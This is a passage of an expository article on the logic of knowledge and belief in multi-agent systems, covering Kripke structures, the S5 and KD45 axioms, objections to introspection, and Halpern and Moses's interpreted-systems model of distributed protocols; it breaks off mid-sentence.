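# Reasoning about knowledge and belief in multi-agent systems: the approach of Halpern and Moses

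## Where the approach came from and its basic picture of knowledge

Reasoning about knowledge is the logical study of what several agents know about the world and about each other. An agent is anything that has its own information and acts on it, such as a person, a computer in a network or a player in a game. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave the field its modern form in 1984, when they used it to explain what computers that exchange messages can and cannot coordinate. Philosophers and economists had already developed most of the underlying ideas, with little contact between the two groups.

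Philosophers who wrote about the logic of knowledge had mostly considered a single knower. A second agent complicates the subject considerably, because each agent may have to reason about what the other knows. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the field's standard textbook, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) give the example of a car sale. The seller has to consider what the buyer knows about the car's value, and the buyer has to consider what the seller knows about what the buyer knows. Most people lose track of such sentences after a few layers, and much of the logic's practical value is that it keeps the layers distinct.

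### Knowing as ruling out

The central idea is that an agent knows a fact when that fact holds in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Suppose someone is walking through San Francisco in sunshine and has heard nothing about the weather in London. This person knows it is sunny in San Francisco because it is sunny there in every situation they cannot rule out. They do not know whether it is raining in London, because it is raining there in some of those situations and not in others. A reliable report of sunshine in London would rule out the rainy situations, so the person would know more.

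The usual term for such a situation is a possible world, meaning one complete way things might be, as far as the model distinguishes them. In a card game, a possible world is a deal of the cards. Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher who first explained knowledge in this way, preferred to speak of "scenarios" and called the common usage a symptom of "intellectual megalomania", a remark that appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*. His worry has little force in computing, where a world can be a description of the state of every processor in a network. A processor cannot distinguish two such worlds if its own state is the same in both. Rapaport, in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a review of a survey that Halpern wrote in 1986, counted such readings of possible worlds "among the clearest, most revealing, and least metaphysically suspect".

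A Kripke structure, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke, puts the picture into mathematical form. For n agents it consists of

- a set S of possible worlds;
- an assignment π, which fixes for each world which basic facts are true there;
- for each agent i, a relation R_i, that is, a set of pairs of worlds. The pair (s, t) belongs to R_i if agent i, in world s, considers world t possible.

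Formulas start from basic facts such as p ("it is sunny in San Francisco") and grow by means of "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and one operator K_i for each agent. K_i φ means that agent i knows φ. A formula is true or false at a particular world, by these rules:

- p is true at s if π makes it true there;
- ¬φ is true at s if φ is not true at s, and φ ∧ ψ is true at s if φ and ψ both are;
- K_i φ is true at s if φ is true at every world t such that (s, t) belongs to R_i.

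The rule for K_i applies to any φ, including one that already contains a K, so it also covers knowledge about knowledge. The same operator defines possibility. Agent i considers φ possible when ¬K_i ¬φ is true, that is, when i does not know that φ is false. An agent who does not know whether φ is true considers both φ and ¬φ possible. Fagin and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Watergate affair, in which Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary. If p means that the burglary took place and X abbreviates K_Nixon K_Dean K_Nixon p, the sentence becomes ¬K_Dean X ∧ ¬K_Dean ¬X.

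For most purposes the textbook also requires each R_i to be an equivalence relation. This means that every world is possible from itself, that if t is possible from s then s is possible from t, and that if t is possible from s and u from t, then u is possible from s. The requirement is natural when an agent's information alone determines what it considers possible, because R_i then links two worlds exactly when agent i has the same information in both.

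### Three cards and two agents

Anna and Bob are each dealt one of three cards, A, B and C, and the third stays face down on the table. With Anna's card written first and Bob's second, the six possible worlds are AB, AC, BA, BC, CA and CB. Each player sees only their own card, so in any of these worlds, each considers two of the six possible.

| Actual world | Worlds Anna considers possible | Worlds Bob considers possible |
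|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | (A, B), (A, C) | (A, B), (C, B) |
| (A, C) | (A, B), (A, C) | (A, C), (B, C) |
| (B, A) | (B, A), (B, C) | (B, A), (C, A) |
| (B, C) | (B, A), (B, C) | (A, C), (B, C) |
| (C, A) | (C, A), (C, B) | (B, A), (C, A) |
| (C, B) | (C, A), (C, B) | (A, B), (C, B) |

Suppose the actual deal is (A, B). Anna knows that Bob holds B or C, because that is true in both worlds of her row, but she does not know which.

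In symbols, the claim that Anna knows that Bob does not know her card is K_Anna ¬K_Bob (Anna holds A). By the rule for K, this requires ¬K_Bob (Anna holds A) to be true at both (A, B) and (A, C).

At (A, B), Bob considers (C, B) possible. Anna holds C in that world, so Bob does not know that she holds A. At (A, C), Bob holds C and considers (B, C) possible. Anna holds B there, so again he does not know that she holds A. Because Bob does not know Anna's card at either (A, B) or (A, C), Anna knows that he does not know it.

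A world that every agent rules out can still matter, because for all one agent knows, another may not have ruled it out. When the deal is (A, B), Anna and Bob can both see that (B, C) is wrong. But if (B, C) were deleted, Bob would have only one world left at (A, C), so he would know Anna's card there. Since Anna considers (A, C) possible, she would no longer know that Bob is ignorant of her card, and the model would be wrong about what she knows in the actual deal.

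In this game the deal determines everything, including who knows what, but in general the plain facts do not determine what the agents know. Fagin and colleagues describe a structure with three worlds, s, t and u, in which it is sunny in San Francisco at s and u but not at t. Agent 1 cannot tell s from t, and agent 2 cannot tell s from u. Agent 1 knows that it is sunny at u but not at s, even though the weather is the same at both. Merging s and u would erase that difference, along with agent 2's uncertainty at s, where agent 2 knows that it is sunny but not whether agent 1 knows. A world therefore has to include the agents' information as well as the plain facts.

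Fagin and colleagues concede that the card game is far from a complete justification for calling K_i "knowledge". They also rely on further examples, and on showing that K_i behaves as the knowledge of a perfect reasoner would. They hold that no single model of knowledge is right, and that different applications need different notions. A philosopher who wants to know what knowledge is may find this evasive, but it is reasonable for analysing networks, provided one remembers that K_i φ means that φ follows from the information agent i has. An outside observer ascribes this knowledge to the agent, and Fagin and colleagues can describe even a wire as knowing something because the agent need not have worked φ out or be able to answer questions about it.

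### Where the parts came from

Medieval logicians already discussed rules for "knows" and "believes", but the modern study began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Logicians had been developing possible worlds since the 1940s as a way to interpret "necessarily" and "possibly", and Kripke brought the method to its present form in 1963. Hintikka applied it to knowledge by taking the relevant worlds to be those compatible with what a person knows. His relation was reflexive and transitive, as Rapaport notes, but unlike the one in the card game, it did not require possibility to run in both directions. During the 1960s philosophers mainly argued over which axioms hold for knowledge.

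The group notions came from other work. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis argued that a convention must be common knowledge to stay in place, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Drivers rely on this at a traffic light, since a driver who knows the rule can't feel safe if another driver may not know it. Friedell's *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969) gave an algebra for sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks", with an operator for complete consensus or "common opinion", and used it to solve a class of two-person games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea and Friedell with the first mathematical one, in a technical report of 1967.

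Robert Aumann, a game theorist, gave another definition of common knowledge in 1976 while proving a theorem about when people can knowingly disagree. Aumann's model has no formulas. Each agent has a partition of the set of worlds, a division into non-overlapping cells, and cannot tell apart two worlds in the same cell. The model represents a fact as an event, the set of worlds where the fact holds. An agent knows an event at a world when the agent's cell containing that world lies entirely inside the event.

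In the card game, this version gives the same result as the logical one. Bob's cells are {(B, A), (C, A)}, {(A, B), (C, B)} and {(A, C), (B, C)}. The event that Anna holds A is {(A, B), (A, C)}, and none of Bob's cells fits inside it. The event that Bob knows she holds A is therefore empty, and the event that he does not know it contains all six worlds. Every cell of Anna's partition lies inside that event, so she knows that he does not know, however the cards are dealt. The table gave the same answer one world at a time. The two versions agree because every partition corresponds to exactly one equivalence relation, and vice versa.

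The approach took one of its problems from computer science. In his 1978 notes on database operating systems, Jim Gray described two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers who may never arrive. Two machines face the same difficulty when either both or neither must carry out a transaction and the connection between them may lose messages.

### Halpern, Moses and the field after 1984

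People who design protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages, often talk about what a machine knows. They say that a sender that has received an acknowledgement knows the packet arrived and can discard its copy, but their proofs avoided the word. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), the journal version of their 1984 conference paper, Halpern and Moses argued that the informal talk was the better guide and gave it an exact meaning. On their account, a processor's knowledge may depend only on its local history, which consists of its initial information and the events it has observed since.

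They could then ask what a group of processors must know to carry out a task together. They ranked the ways a group can know something, from knowledge spread among its members up to common knowledge, and identified tasks that require particular levels. They also proved that common knowledge cannot arise where message delivery is not guaranteed, a result that covers Gray's generals as a special case.

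Fagin and colleagues, Halpern among them, name a 1984 paper by Daniel Lehmann and one by Halpern and Moses as the first to apply knowledge and common knowledge to multi-agent systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces the reading of knowledge as indistinguishability back at least to Lehmann. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences is therefore a little generous when it credits Halpern, in *Joseph Y. Halpern*, with introducing reasoning about knowledge to the study of computing. Halpern and Moses have a stronger claim to having shown what common knowledge does in a network and why its absence matters.

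Their paper won the 1997 Gödel Prize, which is awarded for journal articles in theoretical computer science. According to the citation (EATCS, *Gödel Prize*, 1997), the paper's key insight was to make an informal notion of knowledge rigorous. In 2009 it also won the Dijkstra Prize, which honours distributed computing papers whose influence has been evident for at least a decade.

Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi came to the subject by working with Halpern, Fagin on agents who are not aware of every fact and Vardi on using Kripke structures to analyse logical puzzles. The four wrote *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) while Fagin, Halpern and Vardi were at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California and Moses was at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Much of the book grew out of courses that Halpern taught at Stanford and Moses taught at Weizmann. It collected a decade of results and added new work,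 including programs whose instructions refer directly to what an agent knows.

Meanwhile Halpern had begun trying to bring together researchers from the separate fields. His April 1985 call for papers, *Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning About Knowledge* (Halpern 1985), invited computer scientists, philosophers, linguists and economists to a four-day meeting in March 1986 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The meeting was deliberately small, open only to invited participants and people whose papers had been accepted. According to the programme listed by RankDBLP, Hintikka spoke on reasoning about knowledge in philosophy, Aumann on reasoning about knowledge in economics and Robert Moore on its place in artificial intelligence. In his opening survey, Halpern observed that researchers in these fields shared a remarkable range of concerns but had noticeably failed to communicate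 with one another.

The conference, TARK, came to be held regularly, usually every two years. Its organisers later changed the name from "Reasoning about Knowledge" to "Rationality and Knowledge", as dblp's *Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* records, and kept the initials. According to EATCS's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2009), excitement over the 1984 paper played a central role in starting the series. The mixture of disciplines suited Halpern, who had a doctorate in mathematics. In a self-description reprinted in The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026), Halpern recalled "giving a talk to economists about a subject mainly studied by philosophers". Halpern died on 13 February 2026, aged 72.

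## Axioms for knowledge and for belief

When each possibility relation R_i is an equivalence relation, as in the three-card game, that property settles which general laws K_i obeys. Logicians call these laws S5, a label left over from an early numbering of logics of necessity. Writing φ → ψ for "if φ, then ψ", they are:

| Law | Formal version | What it needs from R_i |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under deduction | (K_i φ ∧ K_i (φ → ψ)) → K_i ψ | Nothing |
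| Necessitation | If φ is true at every world, so is K_i φ | Nothing |
| Truth | K_i φ → φ | Reflexive: every world is possible from itself |
| Positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | Transitive: if t is possible from s, and u from t, then u is possible from s |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | Euclidean: if t and u are both possible from s, then u is possible from t |

Closure holds because if φ and φ → ψ are both true at every world the agent considers possible, ψ must be true at all of them too. Necessitation holds because the worlds the agent considers possible are among the worlds in the structure, so whatever is true at all worlds is true at those. Necessitation applies only to facts that hold throughout a structure, so it is much weaker than the formula φ → K_i φ, which would make agents know everything that is true. That formula fails, for example, when Anna holds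 card A and Bob doesn't know it.

No choice of R_i can make closure or necessitation fail, so anyone who uses possible worlds has to accept agents who know every consequence of what they know. The other three laws depend on the relation:

- **Truth.** If K_i φ is true at s, then φ is true at every world possible from s. Reflexivity makes s one of these worlds.
- **Positive introspection.** Suppose K_i φ is true at s. Take any t possible from s and any u possible from t. By transitivity u is possible from s, so φ is true at u. Hence K_i φ is true at t, whichever t one picked.
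- **Negative introspection.** Suppose K_i φ fails at s, so that φ is false at some u possible from s. Take any t possible from s. By the Euclidean property u is possible from t as well, so K_i φ also fails at t.

An equivalence relation is reflexive and transitive by definition. It is also Euclidean, because if t and u are possible from s, then s is possible from t by symmetry, and so u is possible from t by transitivity. Conversely, as Fagin and colleagues note, any reflexive and Euclidean relation is an equivalence relation, so positive introspection follows from the other laws.

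### How a belief can be false

Many philosophers take the truth axiom to be the main difference between knowledge and belief. The standard logic of belief, KD45, replaces it with the consistency axiom ¬B_i (false), where B_i stands for belief by agent i. Under this axiom, an agent never believes a contradiction. KD45 keeps closure, necessitation and both introspection axioms. The consistency axiom corresponds to a serial relation, meaning that the agent always considers at least one world possible.

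Fagin and colleagues give the example of Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs. Suppose Harry takes drugs at world s but not at world t. Fred considers only t possible, whichever world he is in, so his relation is {(s, t), (t, t)}. It is serial, transitive and Euclidean, but not reflexive, because (s, s) is missing. At s, Fred believes that Harry is drug-free because that is true at t, but it is false at s.

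Fred also believes that his belief is correct, because at t, the only world he considers possible, Harry is drug-free and Fred believes it. Every KD45 agent likewise believes that its beliefs are correct, even when some are false. This follows from a theorem in *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013), according to which a formula is provable in S5 exactly when KD45 proves that the agent believes it (the same operator is read as knowledge in S5 and as belief in KD45).

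A structure can happen to satisfy the truth axiom even though its relation is not reflexive. If Harry were drug-free at both s and t, and the two worlds agreed on every other basic fact, every law of S5 would hold in Fred's structure, but his relation would still not be reflexive. The correspondence between axioms and relations becomes exact when one keeps the worlds and relations fixed and lets the basic facts vary. The truth axiom holds under every such variation only if the relation is reflexive.

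### Objections to introspection

Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, on the grounds that a world can be compatible with everything a person knows even if the person would know more in that world. This additional knowledge may rule out the actual world, so the relation between worlds need not be symmetric.

Fagin and colleagues also give the example of Fred, whose wife Harriet told him she was visiting Alice. He has forgotten this and thinks she may have said she was visiting her brother Bob. But Harriet quarrelled with Bob last week, so Fred would have remembered if she had said "Bob". In the actual world he does not know that she said "Bob", but he considers possible a world where he does know it, so he does not know that he does not know. If Fred were more reflective, he could reason that he would have remembered "Bob" and rule that world out, and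 the negative introspection axiom would hold again.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to reconcile with negative introspection. A woman who has misread her calendar is sure that a Wednesday meeting is on Tuesday. She doesn't know that it is on Tuesday, because it isn't. The axiom implies that she knows she doesn't know this, but she would insist that she does know it.

Positive introspection has had more defenders. Hintikka's argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it, assumes that a person knows something only if their evidence is so strong that no further inquiry could give them reason to stop believing it. If the evidence left open that they do not know it, further inquiry could reveal that they do not. That would give them reason to stop believing it, so the evidence would not have been strong enough for knowledge. Hintikka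 did not recommend this idea of knowledge, which he thought common among philosophers but too strict for science, where evidence should encourage further inquiry rather than end it.

Timothy Williamson attacked the axiom for everyday knowledge in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, sets out the argument in full. The short-sighted Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is, say, 66 inches tall. Let p_i mean that the tree is i inches tall. The premises are:

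- **Margin for error:** if Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. Otherwise his eyes would be telling apart heights that differ by a single inch, which they cannot do. In symbols, K ¬p_i → ¬p_{i+1}.
- **Known margin:** Magoo has thought about his eyesight and knows that the margin for error holds, for every i.
- **Closure:** he knows whatever follows from what he knows.
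- **Positive introspection:** if he knows something, he knows that he knows it.

Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this. Together with the margin for error, which he also knows, this entails that the tree is not 1 inch tall, so by closure he knows that too. The same steps take him from 1 to 2, and after 66 rounds he knows that the tree is not 66 inches tall. But the tree is 66 inches tall, and nobody can know what is false. Williamson therefore rejects positive introspection.

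Some critics instead attack the margin premise, which rests on the idea that a person knows something only if they would also have been right in every sufficiently similar case. In a counterexample by Neta and Rohrbaugh, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone drinks pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery and who would have poisoned the glass had she lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although it could easily have been poisoned. Williamson's supporters can reply that the drinker does not know this, and intuitions about the case are probably not firm enough to settle the question.

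Egré, developing earlier work with Jérôme Dokic, objects that the argument treats two kinds of knowledge as one. Magoo knows by sight that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but he knows the limits of his eyesight by reflection. If the margin premise covers only knowledge by sight, he can come to know by reflection that the tree is not 1 inch tall, but the argument can go no further, because the next step would require him to know this by sight.

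### Information ascribed from outside

People who use S5 for computers answer more simply that the axioms describe information an observer ascribes to an agent and make no claim about human minds. Suppose a sensor measures the tree's height to the nearest inch, with an error of at most one inch either way. If it shows 67, the height could be 66, 67 or 68 inches. Worlds with the same reading are all possible from one another, so possibility is an equivalence relation and both introspection axioms hold.

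Williamson's margin premise fails for the sensor. If the tree is really 66 inches tall, the reading rules out 65 inches, a difference of only one inch. The sensor measures inexactly, but the reading it shows is definite. Williamson can fairly answer that Magoo is different, since Magoo may be unable to tell exactly how tall the tree looks to him. S5 therefore suits a processor with a definite memory state, but it suits a person only when the modeller is willing to treat the person's evidence as equally definite.

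Similarly, the woman with the calendar lacks information that establishes that the meeting is on Tuesday. An observer who knows what information she has can work this out, but that does not mean she can. What she would say if asked depends on what she believes.

### Knowledge and belief in one logic

Some situations require both the knowledge and belief operators. van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, imagine that Bob has an invitation to a Sunday dinner and that his roommate Charlie wants him to think there isn't one. Charlie can aim to know that Bob believes there is no dinner, but not that Bob knows this, because there is a dinner.

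The joint system of Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann (1988) gives each agent S5 knowledge and KD45 belief and connects them with two axioms. Agents believe whatever they know (K φ → B φ), and they know what they believe (B φ → K B φ). It follows that they also know what they do not believe.

*Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (Halpern, 1996) models such a logic for a single agent with a set W of worlds compatible with the agent's information and a non-empty subset W′ that the agent takes seriously. The agent knows what is true in every world in W and believes what is true in every world in W′. Suppose a computer has sent a packet and heard nothing back. W contains a world where the packet arrived and a world where the line was down and the packet was lost. W′ contains only the first. The computer then believes that the packet arrived but does not know that it did, and if the packet was lost,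 the belief is false.

Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, asked whether a logic of this kind needs a separate knowledge operator. The packet example shows that belief alone cannot define knowledge here. Suppose the packet arrived, and compare the sender with a second sender whose information rules out the world where the packet was lost. Both have the same W′, so they have the same beliefs, including beliefs about their own beliefs, but only the second sender knows that the packet arrived.

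### When belief collapses into knowledge

A further axiom looks harmless. If people are certain of something, they usually take themselves to know it, which suggests B φ → B K φ. Halpern calls this positive certainty. Added to the joint system, it makes false belief impossible, an argument that Halpern traces to Wolfgang Lenzen in 1978. Suppose an agent believes p without knowing it:

1. B p and ¬K p (the supposition).
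2. B K p, from B p by positive certainty.
3. K ¬K p, from ¬K p by negative introspection.
4. B ¬K p, from step 3, because agents believe what they know.
5. The agent now believes both K p and ¬K p, which the consistency of belief forbids.

So an agent who believes p must know it, and belief and knowledge are the same thing. In particular, every belief is true.

One of the assumptions must be dropped or restricted. Lenzen weakened S5 by dropping negative introspection, the axiom that the example of the woman with the calendar already made doubtful. Kraus and Lehmann dropped positive certainty. Halpern showed that one can also keep both negative introspection and positive certainty by restricting K φ → B φ to plain facts, meaning formulas that contain no K or B. He pointed out that the standard arguments for that axiom concern only such facts.

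To do this, he changed how to evaluate an agent's beliefs about its own knowledge, treating W′ as if it were the whole of W. The sender then believes that it knows the packet arrived. It also knows that it does not know the packet arrived, but does not believe that it does not know. This result is strange, and Halpern did not press the approach as the best solution. He was most sympathetic to dropping positive certainty, because the resulting models are easy to build.

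### Belief resting on an assumption

Moses and Yoav Shoham (1993) defined belief in terms of knowledge. An agent believes φ relative to an assumption α if it knows that α implies φ, written K(α → φ). For example, a sender may know that if the line is working, the packet has arrived. It then believes, relative to the assumption that the line is working, that the packet has arrived, and this belief is false only if the line is down.

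Positive certainty fails here because the sender believes the packet arrived but doesn't believe that it knows this. That is reasonable, since its information leaves open that the line is down. Protocol designers often reason this way. If the agent learns that α is false, it knows that α implies everything, so by the definition alone it believes everything, including contradictions. Requiring W′ to be non-empty excludes that case but doesn't settle what the agent should believe instead.

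Nir Friedman and Halpern (1994) answered that question by replacing the agent's single assumption with an ordering of worlds by plausibility. The agent knows what is true at every world it considers possible and believes what is true at the most plausible of them. New information rules out worlds, and the agent then believes what is true at the most plausible ones that remain.

Suppose the sender considers three cases possible, from most to least plausible: the packet has arrived, it is waiting in a queue, or the line has been cut. At first the sender believes that the packet has arrived. When it learns that the receiver doesn't have the packet yet, it believes that the packet is in the queue. If it then learns that the queue is empty, it concludes that the line has been cut. At each step the sender knows more of these facts, and its belief about the packet changes completely. These beliefs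 depend largely on the plausibility ordering, which the modeller has to supply. Probabilities can serve a similar purpose when numbers are available.

### Completeness and complexity

An axiom system is sound if every formula it proves is true at every world of every structure of the relevant kind, and complete if it proves every formula that is true at all those worlds. For any number of agents, S5 is sound and complete for equivalence relations, and KD45 is sound and complete for relations that are serial, transitive and Euclidean. In 1992 Halpern and Moses collected such results and showed how to prove them with general techniques.

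The usual proof of completeness, which Fagin and colleagues give in detail, builds one large structure out of formulas. Each world is a set of formulas that is consistent under the axioms and would become inconsistent if any other formula were added. World W is possible for agent i from world V if W contains every φ for which V contains K_i φ. The axioms determine the properties of this relation. For example, the truth axiom ensures that V contains φ whenever it contains K_i φ, so V is possible from itself. The proof then shows that a formula is true at a world exactly when the world contains it. Every consistent formula belongs to some world and so is true there. A formula that is true at every world must therefore be provable, since otherwise its negation would be consistent and true at some world.

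Halpern and Moses also asked how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, true at some world of some structure. A procedure for this also tests whether a formula is a law, because φ is a law exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable. van Ditmarsch and colleagues list the results for S5 and KD45, which are the same for both:

| Language | Difficulty of satisfiability | Meaning of the class |
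|---|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete | NP: a computer can check a proposed solution quickly |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME: a computer can solve the problem in time that grows exponentially with the length of the input |

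"Complete" here means the problem is as hard as any in its class. "Quickly" and "modest" mean the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

With one S5 agent, every satisfiable formula is true in some structure with no more worlds than the formula has symbols. Such a structure is small enough to write down and check, so deciding satisfiability is no harder in principle than it is for propositional logic. With two agents, formulas such as K_1 ¬K_2 K_1 p can require chains of worlds, and each world may require several others. The structure can be exponentially large in the length of the formula, but a program can explore it one branch at a time and reuse its memory.

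Because common knowledge concerns chains of "everyone knows" of every length, adding it to the language makes some short formulas satisfiable only in structures with exponentially long branches. The program can then no longer hold even one branch in a modest amount of memory. Every method for this language takes at least exponential time in the worst cases.

The long running time comes from searching through all possible structures. Given a particular finite structure, such as the six deals of the card game, one can evaluate a formula by starting with its smallest parts and working up to the whole, marking the worlds where each part is true. This takes time proportional to the size of the structure multiplied by the length of the formula, even when the formula includes common knowledge.

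## Knowledge in a running system

In a card game it is obvious what the possible worlds are and which of them a player cannot tell apart, but in a computer network it is not. Sergot (2008), in *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, reports a common complaint that when epistemic logics are used in computing, nothing connects the worlds of a Kripke structure with the states a real machine can be in, and nobody explains what the possibility relation stands for. If this is right, completeness proofs like those for S5 have little practical use, because they concern structures that may have nothing to do with the machine.

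Halpern and Moses first described the machines and their possible histories, then derived the worlds and the possibility relations from that description.

### Local states, runs and points

Suppose a sender S wants to communicate one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver R over a line that may lose messages in either direction. S sends the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives. R does nothing until it receives the bit, and then sends acknowledgements forever. Fagin and colleagues use this example to introduce the vocabulary:

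- An agent's local state is all the information available to it at a given moment. S's local state is its bit, plus the note "ack" once an acknowledgement has arrived. R's local state is blank until it receives the bit, and from then on it is the bit.
- The environment is everything else that matters, such as messages in transit or the condition of the line. Its state here is a record of who has sent what in each round.
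- A global state consists of the environment's state and the local state of every agent at one moment.
- A run is one complete history, that is, a function from the times 0, 1, 2 and so on to global states. A point (r, m) is the run r at time m.
- A system is the set of all runs that could occur.
- An interpreted system is a system together with an assignment π, which fixes the basic facts that hold in each global state.

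Time here means the reading of a clock outside the system, which the agents may or may not be able to see.

An agent cannot distinguish two points when its local state is the same in both. Points serve as the possible worlds, indistinguishability is the possibility relation, and the rule for K_i is unchanged. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so all the laws of S5 hold.

If we leave out the environment's record, only six combinations of local states can occur in the example. These are the three in which the bit is 0:

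| S's local state | R's local state | What R knows about the bit | What S knows about R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank | Nothing | Not whether R has the bit |
| 0 | 0 | It is 0 | Not whether R has the bit |
| 0, ack | 0 | It is 0 | R knows that the bit is 0 |

R knows the bit once R has received it, because S's bit is 0 at every point where R's local state is 0. But R's local state does not change when S receives an acknowledgement, so R never knows that S knows that R has the bit.

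This answers the complaint about the possibility relation, but the modeller must still decide what to include in a local state. Fagin and colleagues ask whether a poker player's state should include an unhappy childhood, and they call describing a system "far more of an art than a science". The decision is usually easier for a processor because the modeller can inspect its memory.

### What a message tells its receiver

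An agent's knowledge at a point depends on which other points exist, and therefore on the whole set of runs. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, considers a run in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If the system also contains runs in which such messages are lost, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has the message. If every message in every run takes exactly one step to arrive, she does know, even though the events of this run are the same in both cases.

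Designers usually specify a system by fixing a protocol for each agent and a context, rather than by listing its runs. The context covers the possible starting states and the way messages travel, and the system is the set of runs that the protocols can produce in that context. Changing a protocol changes the runs, and therefore what an agent learns from receiving a message. In an example adapted from Fagin and colleagues, someone enters true facts into a database and always enters p first if p is true. If the first entry is some other fact q, the database knows that p is false, although nobody has entered anything about p.

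Moses's main illustration is a task he calls Computing the Max. Four agents stand in a line, each with a number, and agent 1 must print the largest of the four and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75. It receives a message from its neighbour, agent 2, that says "100", and 100 is in fact the maximum. Whether agent 1 knows this depends on the setting:

| Setting | Does agent 1 know that the maximum is 100? |
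|---|---|
| Each agent reports only its own number | No, because agent 3 might hold 150 |
| Starting from agent 4, each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has just received | Yes, as soon as the message arrives |
| Each agent reports only its own number, but no number can exceed 100 | Yes, as soon as the message arrives |
| All agents start at time 0 and forward a number only if it is larger than any they have sent before; each message takes one tick of a clock that agent 1 can see; agent 1 knows that no agent is more than three links away | Not at time 1, when the message arrives, but at time 3 if nothing more has come |

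With the clock, agent 1 learns from silence. If agent 4 held 150, that number would reach agent 3 at time 1, agent 2 at time 2 and agent 1 at time 3, so if it has not arrived by then, agent 1 knows that agent 4 does not hold 150. Without a clock, agent 1's local state would be the same at time 3 as at time 1, so agent 1 could learn nothing from the silence.

Agent 1 can hear from all the others and still not know the maximum if it considers it possible that the line has a fifth member. In every correct solution, agent 1 prints 100 only when it knows that 100 is the maximum, which is an example of a general link between knowledge and action.

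### Can a ten-line program know anything?

The program that agent 1 runs might be ten lines long. As Moses says, "It has no soul." It contains no list of possible networks, and its programmer may never have heard of possible worlds. This raises the question of what it could mean for the program to "consider it possible" that there is a fifth agent.

On Moses's account, agent 1 considers it possible that there is a fifth agent if, in some run of the system, there is a fifth agent and agent 1 has the same local state as now. This is a claim about the program and its network, so a designer can prove or refute it without asking whether the program has thoughts.

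In *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), Fagin, Halpern and Vardi contrast two ways of ascribing knowledge to a machine. The older one, used by researchers in artificial intelligence, is based on what the machine's data structures store, such as a sentence in a database. The other, which K_i follows, is based on the information that the machine's state carries. In this second sense, agent 1 may know the maximum without storing a sentence about it. Halpern and Moses allow that the stored-sentence reading suits some applications.

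Moses applies the external reading even to a bedside lamp. A switch that is off "knows" that the lamp is unlit. If any run of the system contains a burnt-out bulb, a switch that is on does not "know" that the lamp is lit. A sceptic may reply that the position of the switch guarantees a fact about the lamp, and that the word "knows" adds nothing.

The guarantee is useful for design because a program has only its local state to go on, so it cannot safely rely on a fact that this state does not guarantee. It may also be unable to use a fact that the state does guarantee, since working that out may take more computing power than the program has. Sometimes this limit does not matter. In cryptography, as Sergot points out, the question is often whether an agent has enough information in principle to decode a message, not whether it has done so.

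### How much an agent remembers

In the 1990 version of their paper, Halpern and Moses let the modeller choose how much of an agent's history counts towards what it knows. They call this the agent's view. Suppose the sender in the bit example has sent a 0 three times and then received an acknowledgement:

| View | What the sender knows |
|---|---|
| Its complete history | The bit is 0, R knows this, and S sent it three times |
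| Its current memory, as described above | The bit is 0 and R knows this, but not how often S sent it |
| Its program counter, which shows only the line of the program it has reached | R knows the bit, but S does not know whether it is 0 or 1 |

An agent forgets when different pasts lead to the same view. A processor whose view is its memory forgets whatever it overwrites. If its view is the program counter, it forgets everything it has learned since the start when it jumps back to the first line. An agent whose view is its complete history never forgets, although facts can still go out of date. At four o'clock, the agent no longer knows that it is three o'clock, but it knows that it once knew this.

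The complete history gives an agent at least as much knowledge of plain facts as any other view. Researchers use it to prove that a task is impossible, because agents who cannot perform a task with their complete histories cannot perform it with less information. A designer looking for an efficient protocol instead tries to show that a much smaller view is enough.

An agent has perfect recall if, at any two points where its current local state is the same, it has passed through the same sequence of local states, ignoring immediate repetitions. An agent that goes from state l to l′ and back to l does not have perfect recall, because it is in l after two different sequences. An agent with perfect recall therefore generally needs an unlimited number of local states, and a finite machine can have perfect recall only if its interactions are limited. Both agents in the bit example have perfect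 recall, even though they do not count messages, because only one sequence leads to each of their local states.

The modeller also has to decide which moments count as points. Fischer and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, complained that the 1984 paper by Halpern and Moses was informal and did not define its concepts rigorously. They supplied their own definitions and used them to compare two protocols, A and B:

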